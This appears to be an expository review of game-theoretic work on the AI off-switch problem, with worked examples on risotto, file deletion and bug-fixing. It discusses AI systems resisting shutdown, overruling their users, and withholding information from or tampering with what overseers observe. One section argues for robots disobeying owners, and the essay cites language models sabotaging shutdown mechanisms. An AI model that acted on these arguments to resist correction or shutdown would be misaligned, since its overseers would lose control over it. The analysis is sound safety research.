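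Suppose the AI could achieve a value of 10 if it knew the right goal, a compromise between the two remaining goals would achieve 4, and people acting without the AI would achieve 6 because they know what they want. If the AI can only compromise or shut down, it should shut down. But it could also avoid the shutdown, study people until it knows which goal is right, and then achieve 10. So it has a reason to resist now, while it is still uncertain, because it can foresee that it will learn the right goal.

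Arbital argues that if designers made the AI believe it couldn't learn any more about the right goal, it would lose its reason to defer. The AI defers because it expects people's actions to depend on the right goal, and if they do, it can learn about the goal by watching them. If some uncertainty really can't be resolved, the AI will average over the remaining possibilities and pursue that average as if it were a fixed goal.

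*Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) proves a limit on what a robot can infer from one action. If the robot's owner leaves her fridge alone, she may want it left alone, or she may not mind either way. If both are equally likely before she acts, and an owner who doesn't mind leaves the fridge alone half the time, the robot can be only 2/3 sure that she wants it left alone, even if she is perfectly rational.

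None of this would harm anyone if the AI ended up with the right goal. An AI that had learned exactly what people want would have no need of an off switch. The danger is that its prior leaves out what they really want. An AI that is certain people want the universe filled with paperclips, and is unsure only about the colour, will find out their favourite colour and then resist being switched off. (The example is from Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022), which also contains an exchange between Yudkowsky and Russell.)

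Russell replies that staying on to learn is an action the AI can propose to people like any other. They might object, for example because the AI is using scarce resources or blocking a railway line. As long as the AI is unsure whether they would object, it does at least as well by asking. He sees no problem with the AI staying on if this is guaranteed to be harmless.

He also thinks the paperclip example assumes its conclusion, because the AI can only be certain of such a bad goal if its designers gave every reasonable goal a probability of zero. A slightly wrong prior need not be a disaster. If the AI ends up with a goal that gives people 99.9% of what the right goal would, they are probably still far better off than without the AI.

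Yudkowsky answers that the AI will stop asking once further evidence is no longer worth the effort of collecting, even if it is still uncertain. He expects that any learning rule we know how to write would by then have settled on a goal far from human values. If somebody did find a rule that worked, it would produce an AI that we never need to correct, which is different from one that lets us correct it.

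Astral Codex Ten concludes that the crux is whether the AI's model of human preferences can be wrong in a way that no evidence will correct. The off-switch game depends on the same question. Russell's reply is valid if the human is rational and the AI knows it. But suppose people stop an AI because its prior is bad, and the AI gives no weight to that possibility. Because it expects the action they stopped to be good for them, their decision looks like a mistake. It then overrules them for the same reason that the care robot overrules an owner it considers unreliable.

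The meaning of the 99.9% figure also depends on how error is measured. Russell measures it by how much people lose, so a small error is harmless by definition. Designers can more easily measure how much of a person's preferences they have captured, but capturing most of them doesn't guarantee a small loss. Suppose a robot knows which of a hundred things in the fridge the owner wants to keep, except for the insulin. It is right about 99% of the items, but nearly all of the possible harm comes from its mistake about the insulin.

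### The case for overruling her

People sometimes give orders they do not mean. Milli and colleagues note that a self-driving car should let its owner take over when it is going too fast in snow, but shouldn't let a child switch on manual driving by accident. A robot that always obeyed would be limited by the judgement of whoever gave the orders.

A care robot's obedience can harm its owner. Suppose the robot is right that 95% of clear-outs are good, and its supervisor is right only 60% of the time. Asking is worth 5.3 and acting is worth 8.5, so a rule that the robot must always ask would leave the owner worse off by 3.2 every time. She would presumably agree afterwards that the robot should have gone ahead.

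Disobeying can also be the more careful choice. If the owner points at her insulin and tells the robot to throw it away, the robot protects what she wants by disobeying. The off-switch game understates the harm that obedience can do because its payoff is never below 0 when the robot is off. A car that obeys an order to switch off on a motorway may do more harm than one that ignores the order and drives to the next exit.

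It is also inconsistent to reject the robot's judgement merely because it is fallible, since the human's judgement is fallible too. A rule of always obeying her treats her as if she were never wrong. Ignoring good evidence about which of them is more reliable on a certain kind of question will lead to more harm.

### The case against

People most need the off switch when the robot's estimates are wrong. A robot that uses those same estimates to decide whether the switch should work will disable it in exactly those cases. A robot that is 95% confident when it should be 70% confident does the same calculation as one whose 95% confidence is justified, so it finds the same reason to act. Designers who allow the justified robot to overrule the human also allow the overconfident one to do so, unless somebody can check the robot's confidence independently.

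The two kinds of error also do very different amounts of harm. She can usually reconsider a wrongful refusal. If the clear-out could happen tomorrow with a tenth of its value intact, a wrongful refusal would lose 9 instead of 10, and even the robot that is rightly 95% sure would do better to ask. But some things a robot might do are irreversible, and Neth points out that a single failure to defer could then be catastrophic. He also sees no good reason to think such failures would be very rare.

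A robot's mistakes are also likely to be repeated, because every robot with the same software will have the same gap in its model, while owners may err for different reasons, such as misreading a label or being distracted. If a thousand households use the overconfident care robot, each loses 4.7 per clear-out on average, and none of the robots asks a question that could reveal the problem.

Finally, the payoffs in these games do not depend on who decides. Many people care who decides, even when somebody else would choose better. If being consulted is worth more than 0.05 to the owner, the robot should ask her even if everything else it believes is correct.

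Milli and colleagues take a position between these two. They think robots should eventually decide for themselves when to follow an order, but should err on the side of obedience until their models are more reliable. The robot can't be the only judge of when its model is reliable enough, since a robot whose model is missing a feature may be just as confident as one whose model is complete.

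## A robot that learns the human's preferences before it decides

In the 2017 game, the robot has already formed its beliefs when play begins. Wängberg and colleagues reduce those beliefs to five statistics but do not model where they come from. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues mention that the human can tell the robot something about what she wants, but their game starts after that communication, with whatever uncertainty is left. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game*, which Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon released in April 2025, makes this communication part of the game.

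In a signalling game, one player knows something that the other does not, and sends a message before the other moves. Here the human knows her own tastes, and the game has four steps:

1. Nature draws the human's type, which consists of her tastes and some random noise that will disturb her judgement.
2. She sends the robot a message, which is a list of choices she has made between options.
3. The robot uses the message to update its belief about her tastes. It then acts, asks or does nothing.
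4. If the robot asks, she decides whether its proposal goes ahead.

An ordinary signalling game ends at step 3, so the three researchers call theirs "modified". They look for a perfect Bayesian equilibrium. In their main results, however, each type of human can send only one message, so she makes no decision at step 2. The game then reduces to a learning problem followed by the familiar off-switch game.

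### Learning a taste for butter

Suppose the human wants to make a good risotto and can vary only the amount of butter, from 1 to 9. Her enjoyment follows a curve that the robot cannot see. She tells it which amount she prefers in each of eight pairs, such as 6.5 over 3.5, 7 over 1.5, and 1 over 9.

The robot's belief is a *Gaussian process*, which is a probability distribution over whole curves. Before the message, the robot considers almost any smooth curve possible and expects nearby amounts of butter to taste similar. It then drops every curve that contradicts one of her comparisons, or makes such curves less likely if her choices are noisy. At any amount of butter, the remaining curves have an average height and a spread, and the spread is smaller near amounts she has compared. The exact updated distribution is lopsided, so Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon approximate it with another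 Gaussian process, which makes the robot's belief about the difference between any two recipes a bell curve.

Even an unlimited number of noiseless comparisons would not reveal her exact curve, because any curve that ranks the amounts in the same order would lead to the same choices. The robot therefore learns which recipes she likes better, but it has to rely on its prior for how much better. It needs both because, when it is unsure whether a new recipe is an improvement, it must weigh the possible gain against the possible loss. Noisy choices can help, because a robot that knows how large the noise is can infer that she likes two recipes about equally when she often changes her mind between them.

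### What one question is worth

The robot proposes a new recipe to the human, whose usual recipe is the best one she already knows. If the robot acts, she gets the new recipe, and if it does nothing, she gets the usual one. If it asks, she picks the recipe that looks better to her, but random noise shifts her impression of each. Both players' payoffs equal her true enjoyment of the recipe she gets, without the noise.

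Let m be the mean of the robot's belief about the new recipe's advantage and s its standard deviation. Let v be the variance of the noise on each recipe, and let T = √(s² + 2v). Measured from the usual recipe, doing nothing is worth 0, acting is worth m, and asking is worth

m × Φ(m/T) + (s²/T) × φ(m/T)

Here Φ(z) is the probability that a draw from a standard bell curve falls below z, and φ(z) is the height of the curve at z. The first term is the average advantage times the probability that she approves. The second is what the robot gains because she is more likely to approve better recipes. This is the 2016 formula, except that bell-curve noise replaces the soft-max rule and the robot has learned the mean and spread from her message.

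Suppose m is 1 and s is 2. If she makes no mistakes, T is 2 and asking is worth 0.69 + 0.70, or about 1.40. Acting is worth only 1, so the robot asks. If the noise on each recipe has variance 6, T rises to 4 and asking is worth 0.599 + 0.387, or about 0.985. This is less than 1, so the robot acts without asking. At this noise level, she would pick the worse recipe about 32% of the time, and the robot would be wrong about 31% of the time if it acted.

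The table compares this case with one where the robot has received a longer message, which leaves the mean at 1 but reduces the standard deviation to 0.5. Acting is worth 1 in both cases.

| Noise variance on each recipe | Value of asking if s = 2 | Value of asking if s = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.40 | 1.004 |
| 1 | 1.26 | 0.80 |
| 6 | 0.985 | 0.64 |

With a noise variance of 1, the first robot asks and the second does not. The more the human tells the robot, the less reason it has to let her decide, as Yudkowsky warned.

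### The four cases

Proposition 4.1 sorts the robot's choices by two questions: whether the human makes mistakes, and whether the robot is uncertain about her tastes.

| | Robot is certain of her tastes | Robot is uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| **She is rational** | Asking is as good as the better of the other moves | Asking is always optimal |
| **She makes noisy choices** | Asking is never optimal | Asking is optimal if its value is at least that of the other moves |

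Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon say that this matches the 2016 result, and the reasoning is the same. (If the robot is certain and the two recipes are exactly equal, all three moves tie.) Their contribution is to derive the result for a robot that learns her preferences with a working machine-learning method.

They also treat any failure to ask as disabling the switch. This is reasonable for a robot that cooks the new recipe without permission, but a robot that does nothing hasn't overruled anyone and is much less dangerous.

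### The price of a message

So far, communicating has not reduced the human's payoff. Suppose instead that each comparison in her message reduces it slightly, and that answering the robot's question reduces it by the same amount. The robot moves after she has sent the message, so only the reduction from answering affects its choice. As in Freedman and Gleave's version of the off-switch game, the robot asks only if Δ exceeds that reduction. In the example, Δ is 0.40 with a noiseless human and about 0.26 with a noise variance of 1.

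If messages to the robot carry a penalty, a robot that is certain of the human's preferences never asks her, even if she is rational. Without the penalty, asking is exactly as good as the best alternative, so even a small penalty makes it worse. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon advise a person who wants to keep the off switch not to penalise messages to the robot.

Their cost measure has a flaw. They set the cost of each message in proportion to the absolute value of the usual recipe's score, because comparisons do not fix a unit for her enjoyment. But comparisons do not fix a zero point either. If the usual recipe scores 0, questions have no cost. Adding 100 to every recipe's score leaves her preferences unchanged but gives questions a high cost, so the robot may stop asking. Setting the cost in proportion to the *difference* between two standard recipes' scores would avoid this.

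### Would she tell the truth?

When the human can choose what to tell the robot, an honest message is always best for her (Proposition 4.3). Her message matters only if the robot will decide by itself, since otherwise she makes the choice. If she misleads the robot into rating the worse recipe higher, it will cook that recipe and she will have to eat it. Lying helps the speaker when the listener wants something different, as in the bakers' game, where a soft owner gained by looking tough.

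The proof shows that misleading the robot about the two recipes harms her, but a truthful message can still mislead it about other recipes. Suppose that her usual risotto has 3 units of butter, the robot is about to propose 8, and asking her first isn't worthwhile. Her message can compare only 5 units with 6. She prefers 6 to 5, but she would find 8 sickening. If she truthfully says that she prefers 6, the robot will guess that she likes more butter and will cook with 8. If she falsely says that she prefers 5, it will keep to 3, which is what she wants. She can exploit this only if she knows what the robot will propose and how it will interpret her message. Otherwise, honesty is a sensible policy.

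The three researchers do make an exception for a human whose choices are affected by random noise. The new recipe may be better for her even though the noise will make her choose the usual one. They write that in this case, her best message leads the robot to the wrong estimate, so that it also prefers the usual recipe. But this message is best only by her mistaken judgement. If the new recipe is truly worth 1 more to her, misleading the robot lowers her true payoff by 1. A human who foresaw her mistake and wanted to maximize her true payoff would want the robot to be so confident in the new recipe that it didn't ask her.

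They add that such a lie depends on one particular draw of the noise and would not benefit the human in a repeated game, where she cares about the long run. They leave the proof to future work and from then on assume that her messages are honest.

### A thousand simulated humans

Robots make approximations too, and updating the belief is the hardest part of the robot's calculation. To test how much this matters, Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon ran 1,000 simulations. In each one, they drew a human's tastes from a Gaussian process and generated 30 noisy preferences as her message, with a noise variance of 1. The robot then updated its belief in four different ways:

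- **A single best estimate**, with no measure of uncertainty. They treat this as equivalent to an ordinary neural network.
- **The Laplace approximation**, which fits a bell curve around the best estimate.
- **Expectation propagation**, which chooses the bell curve's mean and spread to match those of the exact belief.
- **Sampling from the exact, lopsided belief**, which takes the most computation.

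The robot with a single estimate never asked. The other three made similar decisions, and the researchers judge that exact sampling came closest to the best decisions. They conclude that representing uncertainty approximately is much better than not representing it at all.

The first result follows from Proposition 4.1, which shows that a robot with no uncertainty never gains by asking a noisy human. The comparison among the other three is more informative because it suggests that an approximation that needs little computation may be enough. But the published results give only the percentage of each decision, so they do not show how much the humans gained or lost.

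In our example, with m = 1, s = 2 and a noise variance of 1, asking is worth 1.26. A robot that kept only the mean would value asking at 0.76, because it would expect to learn nothing from her answer. It would therefore act without asking, and she would lose about 0.26 on average.

The simulation also favoured the robots, because the humans' preferences came from the same kind of process that the robots assumed. It therefore tests how well the robots calculate, but not whether their prior is sensible.

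### When she cannot tell the difference

A person comparing two similar risotto recipes may prefer to say "I can't tell". Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon model this with a threshold. If the recipes differ in value by more than the threshold, she always picks the better one. If not, she returns both, and her payoff is the set of the two recipes' values, each reduced by a small penalty for not choosing.

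Suppose the threshold is 2 and the penalty is 0.5. The new recipe is 2 better than the usual one with probability 0.8, which she would not notice, and 4 worse with probability 0.2, which she would. Acting is worth 1.6 − 0.8 = 0.8. If the robot asks, she stops the bad recipe, and otherwise she returns both. The expected payoffs form a set with two members:

- 0.8 × (2 − 0.5) = 1.2, if we count the new recipe
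- 0.8 × (0 − 0.5) = −0.4, if we count the usual one

The paper gives two rules for comparing such a set with a single number. Under the first, the robot asks only if the lowest value in the set is at least as good as the alternatives, so here it acts. Under the second, only the highest value needs to be that good, so here it asks. The results in the four cases are much the same as before, except that a robot that is certain now loses by asking only when the difference is too small for her to notice. The model does not specify which risotto is served when she returns both, although in practice this would determine how much asking was worth.

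### Two goals that conflict

She may also be unable to choose because she cares about two things and has no fixed rate for trading one against the other. For example, a new recipe may taste better but be worse for her health. Such preferences are *incomplete*, because for some pairs of options she neither prefers one nor finds the two equally good.

In *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (December 2025), Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon examine what happens if we force her to choose anyway. They assume that she settles each conflict by weighting her two goals, and that the weights vary a little from one occasion to the next. Suppose a new recipe scores 4 higher on taste and 3 lower on health than her usual one, and her weight on taste averages about a half, with a standard deviation of 0.1. She prefers the new recipe whenever that weight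 exceeds 3/7, which happens about 76% of the time, and chooses the usual one the other 24%. Neither choice is a mistake, but a robot that assumes she has a single fixed goal will treat the variation as noise.

This can lead the robot to overrule her. If it treats the average weights as her true preference and is certain of the scores, it values the new recipe at 0.5. Asking is then worth only 0.76 × 0.5 = 0.38, so it acts without asking. Benavoli and colleagues see the same problem in how developers train language models, where people must pick the better of two answers and cannot call them incomparable. They call this procedure "flawed from the start". Their argument shows that forced choices can make a conflict look like noise, but they do not test how often this happens in real training data.

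Their remedy is to let her report that she cannot compare the options and to have the robot learn both scores. Proposition 5 states that if she is rational, no other move is better on both scores than asking. They say this recovers the earlier result.

Asking is sure to be at least as good as acting only if one recipe is always better than the other on both scores. In this model, the human keeps the usual recipe unless the new one is better on both. Suppose the robot's beliefs about the new recipe's advantage on each score are independent, with a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 2. Acting without asking is then worth 1 on each score. If the robot asks, the human approves the new recipe only when both advantages are positive, so the value of asking on each score is the 1.40 we found earlier times the 69% chance that the other score is also better, or about 0.965. Acting is therefore better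 on both scores, even though the human is rational and the robot is uncertain.

She makes no errors in this example, but she turns down mixed results, which the robot expects to be good for her on average. If she allowed every recipe except those worse on both scores, asking would be worth about 1.12 on each score, and the robot would ask. So whether the robot defers depends on what happens when she cannot choose, and a designer has to decide that explicitly.

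### Choosing what to propose

The earlier games take the robot's proposal as given. Benavoli and colleagues compare three ways for the robot to choose it. A "natural" robot proposes the recipe with the greatest expected improvement, assuming that the human will recognise the improvement. A "collaborative" robot also allows for her errors. A "corporate" robot proposes whatever she is most likely to accept.

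Suppose she is rational and the robot has two candidates. It expects the first to be better than the usual recipe by 1, with a standard deviation of 0.5, and the second by 3, with a standard deviation of 4. She would accept the first with a probability of about 98% and the second with a probability of about 77%. The corporate robot offers the first, which is worth about 1.0 to her, although offering the second would be worth about 3.5. It can keep making small, safe suggestions for a long time, and the researchers point out that companies that charge by use profit from frequent conversations. All three robots ask permission, so a robot can serve her badly even if it always defers to her.

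### Putting shutdown first

The December paper also treats shutdown as an instruction the human gives along with her preferences. The robot should shut down if she tells it to, stay on if she does not, and otherwise do its task well. Benavoli and colleagues cite 2025 experiments in which language models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, sometimes sabotaged a shutdown mechanism to finish a task.

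A robot that always prefers being on will resist shutdown, and one that always prefers being off will switch itself off without being told. Carey encountered the second problem when he gave his robot a large reward for shutting down. Proposition 6 shows that the robot's preference about shutdown has to depend on the human's current instruction. This is hard to learn from examples. If the training data omit the instruction she gave each time, the robot learns only whether she chose shutdown more than half the time.

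A robot with a built-in bonus for obeying, the obvious design, will still disobey if it can finish enough extra tasks to outweigh the bonus, however large that finite bonus is. If the bonus is 100 and each task is worth 10, the robot obeys when disobeying would let it finish one more task, but disobeys when it could finish eleven more. An infinite bonus doesn't help, because infinity plus 1 equals infinity plus 5, so an obedient robot could no longer tell good work from bad.

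Ordinary utilities are *Archimedean*, meaning that enough small gains add up to more than any large one. Benavoli and colleagues use *non-Archimedean* utilities, which lack this property, and rank options *lexicographically*, the way a dictionary orders words. The robot first compares options by whether they obey the shutdown instruction, and compares them by task value only if they tie. It therefore prefers obeying and finishing no tasks to disobeying and finishing a million. Among the options that obey, it picks the most useful one.

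Giving shutdown strict priority solves the problem as the researchers state it, where the robot chooses whether it shuts down. Strict priorities become awkward when outcomes are uncertain. The researchers note that a robot with an absolute rule against killing might refuse to drive, because every journey carries some risk of a fatal accident. They think shutdown is easier because the instruction is clear. But if a precaution made a future shutdown command even slightly more likely to work, a robot that gave this strict priority would take the precaution however much it interfered with its task.

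They also assume that noise never affects her shutdown instruction, only her views about the task. The robot would therefore obey a child who pressed the switch by accident. That may be worth accepting to get a switch that works, but the robot obeys reliably here because obedience is built into the model, while in the risotto game it defers only if it expects the answer to be useful. They leave for future work the question of how to build such a ranking into a real system.

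### A prior that both players share

Everything the robot learns in the risotto game depends on the prior, which includes how smooth the human's tastes are and how noisy her choices are. The model treats all of this as common knowledge, an assumption that Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon themselves call "unlikely to hold in real-world applications".

As in the 2016 game, the prior can decide the outcome once the human makes mistakes. The robot that believes m = 1 and s = 2 and faces a noise variance of 6 acts without asking because it expects to gain about 0.015 by doing so. If the correct mean is −1, acting gives the human −1 on average, while asking would have given her about −0.015, so the robot's decision loses her about 0.985.

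Her message will correct errors in the prior only if they bear on her choices. If she has compared risottos that differ only in butter, the robot has learned nothing about saffron, and any error in its prior about saffron remains. A prior that makes sharp changes in taste too unlikely is also dangerous, because the robot may be confident that slightly more of an ingredient will be slightly better when it will make her ill.

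The researchers suggest looking for priors that favour asking, especially where the stakes are high. In the example, raising the robot's standard deviation from 2 to 2.05 would be enough to make it ask. This change would lose only about 0.015 if the robot's original belief was right, and gain 0.985 if the mean was really −1. But every comparison the human sends narrows the belief again, so a wider prior only delays when the robot stops asking. To keep it asking, the designer would have to limit how confident it can become and accept some unnecessary questions from a robot that had learned the human's tastes correctly.

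## A robot that knows things the human does not

In the 2016 and 2017 off-switch games, the human knows what the action is worth to her, and the robot knows nothing that she doesn't. A powerful AI system would probably know much that its supervisor did not, because it could have more sensors and compute faster. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, including Stuart Russell, 2024; presented at AAAI 2025) therefore gives each player private information. The robot wants exactly what the human wants, and the human always makes the best choice she can with the information she has. Even so, the robot sometimes does best for her by acting without asking.

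### The File Deletion Game

Nature first draws a *state* S, which covers everything that affects the outcome, including the human's preferences. Each player then privately observes something about the state, and the moves proceed as in the earlier games. Both players receive u_a(S) if the action goes ahead and u_o(S) if it does not. In the earlier games u_o(S) was always 0, but here it can vary with the state, so the model could represent a car that does harm by stopping on a motorway. Garber and colleagues still set it to 0 in their examples.

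Both players know the payoffs, the probability of each state and how the observations arise. They are unsure only about the actual state and what the other player has seen.

In the main example, the human wants to delete some files. Her computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and only she knows which. The robot has either legacy code, which works on version 1.0, or modern code, which works on version 2.0, and only the robot knows which. The four combinations are equally likely, and running the code has these payoffs:

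| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

Modern code crashes the older system, while legacy code on the newer system merely fails to delete anything.

If the robot always asks, the human learns nothing about the code from its question. On version 1.0, running the code is worth (3 − 5) ÷ 2 = −1 on average, so she refuses. On version 2.0, it is worth (−1 + 5) ÷ 2 = 2, so she approves. The expected payoff is (−1 + 5) ÷ 4 = 1.

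Suppose the robot runs legacy code without asking and asks only about modern code. The human should still refuse on version 1.0 and approve on version 2.0. The expected payoff rises to (3 − 1 + 5) ÷ 4 = 7/4.

The two plans have different results in only one of the four states, version 1.0 with legacy code, where the code would work but she would have stopped it. When the robot has legacy code, her answer is always wrong, because she refuses it on the version where it works and approves it on the version where it doesn't. Asking about legacy code is worth −1/2 on average, and running it is worth 1. When the robot has modern code, her answer is always right.

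A rational human who lacks a fact can therefore look to the robot just like the anti-rational type in the 2017 game. In that model's terms, r_g and r_b are both 0 when the code is legacy and both 1 when it is modern. But her errors here come from missing information. If the robot could tell her which code it had, she would decide correctly every time, and always asking would be worth (3 + 5) ÷ 4 = 2.

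### Best pairs and mere equilibria

A *policy* specifies a move for each thing a player might observe. We called this a strategy in the bakers' game. Garber and colleagues study *optimal policy pairs*, which are the pairs with the highest expected payoff. In the File Deletion Game, the robot has nine policies and the human has four, and the pair with an expected payoff of 7/4 is the best of the 36 combinations.

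An equilibrium only requires that neither player can gain by changing policy alone. Suppose the robot asks about legacy code and switches itself off if the code is modern, while the human approves on version 1.0 and refuses on version 2.0. The human can't gain by changing her policy, because the robot asks her only about legacy code. The robot can't gain either. If it asked about modern code, she would approve it exactly when it crashes her computer, and running modern code without asking is worth 0 on average, the same as switching off. So this is an equilibrium, but it is worth only 3/4, and the players can reach 7/4 only if both change their policies.

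Every optimal pair is an equilibrium, because the players share a payoff and neither can raise it by changing strategy alone. By studying only optimal pairs, Garber and colleagues assume that the players have already solved the coordination problem. A misunderstanding between them therefore can't explain why the robot fails to ask.

Real systems may not coordinate so well. Garber and colleagues prove that deciding whether any pair reaches a given payoff is NP-complete, so nobody knows a method that is fast for every large game. They prove this by rewriting a problem already known to be this hard as an off-switch game. That problem is to split the nodes of a network into two groups with as many links as possible between them. Their results may not apply to a system that fails to find the best pair.

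### When one player knows all that the other knows

The robot's observation is *redundant* if it gives no information about the state beyond what the human has seen. For example, the robot might have only a blurred photograph of a screen on which the human can read the version number. Garber and colleagues prove that, in this case, the robot always asks in at least one optimal pair.

This is because, given what the human has seen, running the code has an average value that the robot's observation cannot change. So the best plan is to run the code if that average exceeds the value of switching the robot off, and to stop it otherwise. The human can make that choice herself if the robot asks.

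By the same argument, if the human's observation is redundant, the robot never asks in some optimal policy pair. In both cases, the better-informed player may know little about the state, as long as the other player's observation adds nothing. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' theorem about a rational human is a special case in which the human knows her own payoff and the robot has observed nothing that she has not.

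Garber and colleagues write that a rational AI "always defers to a more informed human", which is slightly more than they prove. If both players have seen the same thing, always asking and never asking are equally good, so the robot has no reason to prefer asking. The result for redundant humans is consistent with Yudkowsky's warning about AI systems that have finished learning what people want.

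### More information and fewer questions

Garber and colleagues show with two examples that a robot should not always ask more as the human learns more or as the robot knows less, although the two extreme cases suggest that it should.

The first is a variant of the File Deletion Game with three equally likely versions of the operating system and two equally likely types of code.

| | Code A | Code B |
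|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +1 | −5 |
| Version 1.1 | −2 | +3 |
| Version 2.0 | +3 | +3 |

If the human can see only the first digit of the version number, she refuses when it is 1 and approves when it is 2. The robot's best policy is always to ask, and the pair is worth (3 + 3) ÷ 6 = 1. (The appendix to the full paper gives 2/3 at one point, but the paper's diagram has the correct value.)

If she can see the whole number, she also approves on version 1.1, where the code is worth 1/2 on average. The robot now runs code A without asking and asks only about code B. This pair is worth (1 − 2 + 3 + 3 + 3) ÷ 6 = 4/3.

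The robot stops asking about code A because the human's new information makes her worse at judging it, even though she becomes better at judging code in general. When she refused code A on both version 1.0 and version 1.1, she prevented a loss of 2 and gave up a gain of 1, so her refusals were useful overall. Once she approves it on 1.1, she refuses it only on 1.0, where it would have worked.

In the second example, the robot can offer to fix all the bugs in the human's program. The human is equally likely to be a novice or an expert, and only she knows which. The program is equally likely to have few, some or many bugs.

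| | Few bugs | Some bugs | Many bugs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novice | +2 | +3 | +4 |
| Expert | −4 | −1 | +2 |

Whether or not the robot can count the bugs exactly, a novice should accept its help and an expert should refuse it. If the robot can tell all three cases apart, it asks when there are few or some bugs and goes ahead when there are many. The action then happens exactly when it is good, so the pair is worth 11/6.

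Suppose the robot can no longer distinguish some bugs from many. An expert's refusal raises the payoff by 1 in one of these cases and lowers it by 2 in the other, so the robot does better on average by going ahead in both. It now asks only when there are few bugs, which is one third of cases instead of two thirds, and the payoff falls to 5/3.

Garber and colleagues explain both results by which sets of states the players can single out for action. New information makes new sets available, and the players pick the best one. In the deletion example, seeing the full version number lets them run the code in every state except the one worth −5. Reaching that set happens to require fewer questions, whereas reaching the best set in the bug-fixing example requires more.

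They also point out that being asked can itself give the human information. In the File Deletion Game, she can infer from the robot's question that the code is modern. The examples above don't depend on such inferences, though, because in all three games her policy in the optimal pair is the one she would choose if she ignored whether the robot asked.

### Why the payoff never falls

Better information can reduce asking, but it cannot reduce the payoff of the best pair of policies. A player who receives a more detailed observation can ignore the extra detail and follow her old policy. For example, a human who sees version 1.1 can act as if she had seen only the 1. The old payoff therefore remains available, so the best pair must do at least as well. Free information never hurts a single decision-maker, and this argument extends that result to two players.

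The exact definition of blurring matters. Suppose each player sees one of two digits, each equally likely to be 1 or 2, and acting is worth 2 if the digits differ and −1 if they match. The best pair of strategies is worth 3/4 on average. If instead the human learns only whether the digits differ and the robot learns nothing, the best pair is worth 1. The players now know less between them, since the two digits already determined whether there was a match. They do better because neither could work that out alone, and now the human is told.

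Garber and colleagues exclude such cases by requiring the noise to affect each player's observation separately, although a shared random draw may determine the kind of noise added to each. Under that definition, a 2010 theorem by Ehud Lehrer, Dinah Rosenberg and Eran Shmaya also gives the converse, that one arrangement of observations must be more informative than another if it is at least as good whatever the payoffs and the prior.

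The guarantee also needs a human who understands what a question from the robot implies. Garber and colleagues study one who doesn't and who decides from her own observation alone. They cite experiments in which people who could not coordinate beforehand reasoned only one or two steps about each other, so she may be the more realistic model. Learning more can make things worse for her:

| | Code A | Code B |
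|---|---|---|
| Version 1 | +1 | +1 |
| Version 2 | +2 | −3 |
| Version 3 | −4 | −4 |

If the human can tell only whether she has version 3, she approves on the other two versions, where the code is worth 1/4 on average. The robot then asks about code A and switches itself off when it has code B, for a payoff of 1/2. If she can see the exact version, she refuses on version 2, because the code is worth −1/2 on average there. The robot then does best by asking about both types of code, and the payoff drops to 1/3. She could have kept the payoff at 1/2 by realising that the robot would ask only about code A and approving on version 2.

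A robot that expects her to reason this way has a motive to keep information from her. Garber and colleagues compare this robot with those in *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (2024), which can gain by tampering with what a human observes. Withholding information can harm her even more if she doesn't know what the robot wants.

### Messages that are too short

If the robot bypasses the human because she lacks a fact, the obvious remedy is to let it tell her. Garber and colleagues let each player send one message from a fixed list before the robot moves, and sending a message doesn't itself change the payoffs. If the robot's list is long enough to describe everything it might have seen, then in at least one optimal pair of strategies the robot always asks the human. If the human's list is long enough to describe everything she might have seen, then in at least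 one optimal pair the robot never asks, because it can learn all she knows and decide by itself.

A longer list that is still too short can make the robot ask less. The paper's example is abstract, but we can treat it as another deletion task, with three types of code and four equally likely models of computer. Code types 1 and 2 each have probability 1/4, and type 3 has probability 1/2.

| | Type 1 | Type 2 | Type 3 |
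|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | +20 | −40 | −2 |
| Model 2 | −40 | +20 | −2 |
| Model 3 | −40 | −40 | +3 |
| Model 4 | +40 | +40 | +20 |

With no messages, the robot does best by always asking. The human approves only on model 4, and the pair is worth 7.5.

With two messages, the robot does best by using one for type 1 and the other for type 2, and running type 3 without asking, which is worth 9.875. If it always asked, two of the three types would have to share a message, and it could achieve at most 9.75. Running type 3 without asking frees both messages for the types where a wrong answer loses the most. With a third message, always asking becomes optimal again and is worth 10.375.

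(In the paper, type 3 on model 3 would be worth 2 at these probabilities. The two plans then tie at 9.75, so the printed example does not quite prove the claim. Changing the 2 to a 3 repairs it.)

Here the second message reduces asking from all cases to half. Garber and colleagues can push that share as close to zero as they like by making types 1 and 2 rarer and raising the stakes when they occur.

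A further example limits the human's messages instead. If she cannot send any, the robot asks her in 20% of cases and the pair's payoff is 1. If she can send one of two messages, it asks in 40% of cases and the payoff is 1.3.

But their measure counts a robot that switches itself off as failing to ask. In this example, when the human is silent, the robot switches itself off in 80% of cases and asks in the rest, so it never overrides her. When she sends a message, it acts without permission 20% of the time. If the concern is that a robot might disable its off switch, the message made this robot more dangerous, even though it also led the robot to ask more often.

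### Maximising payoff or keeping the robot deferential

*The Oversight Game (2025)* summarises Garber and colleagues as finding that private information leads "even aligned agents to resist shutdown". Although such a robot is serving the human as well as anyone could, Garber and colleagues give two reasons to care about its resistance. First, it is useful to know when a robot will avoid its off switch, whether or not that is good. Second, the payoff that the players try to maximise may leave out some of what the human wants, because a payoff function cannot express every kind of preference.

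A designer could require the robot to ask. The table shows the resulting loss in each example, assuming that the human replies as well as she can and the robot cannot send messages.

| Game | Always asking | Best pair | Cost of the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| File Deletion Game | 1 | 7/4 | 3/4 |
| Three versions, she sees the first digit | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Three versions, she sees the full number | 7/6 | 4/3 | 1/6 |
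| Bug-fixing, robot with blurred vision | 3/2 | 5/3 | 1/6 |
| Bug-fixing, robot with exact count | 3/2 | 11/6 | 1/3 |

Forcing a robot to ask every time can lose more even when that robot would already ask more often by choice. In the bug-fixing game, the robot with the exact count asks twice as often as the other when unrestricted, but forcing it to ask every time loses twice as much.

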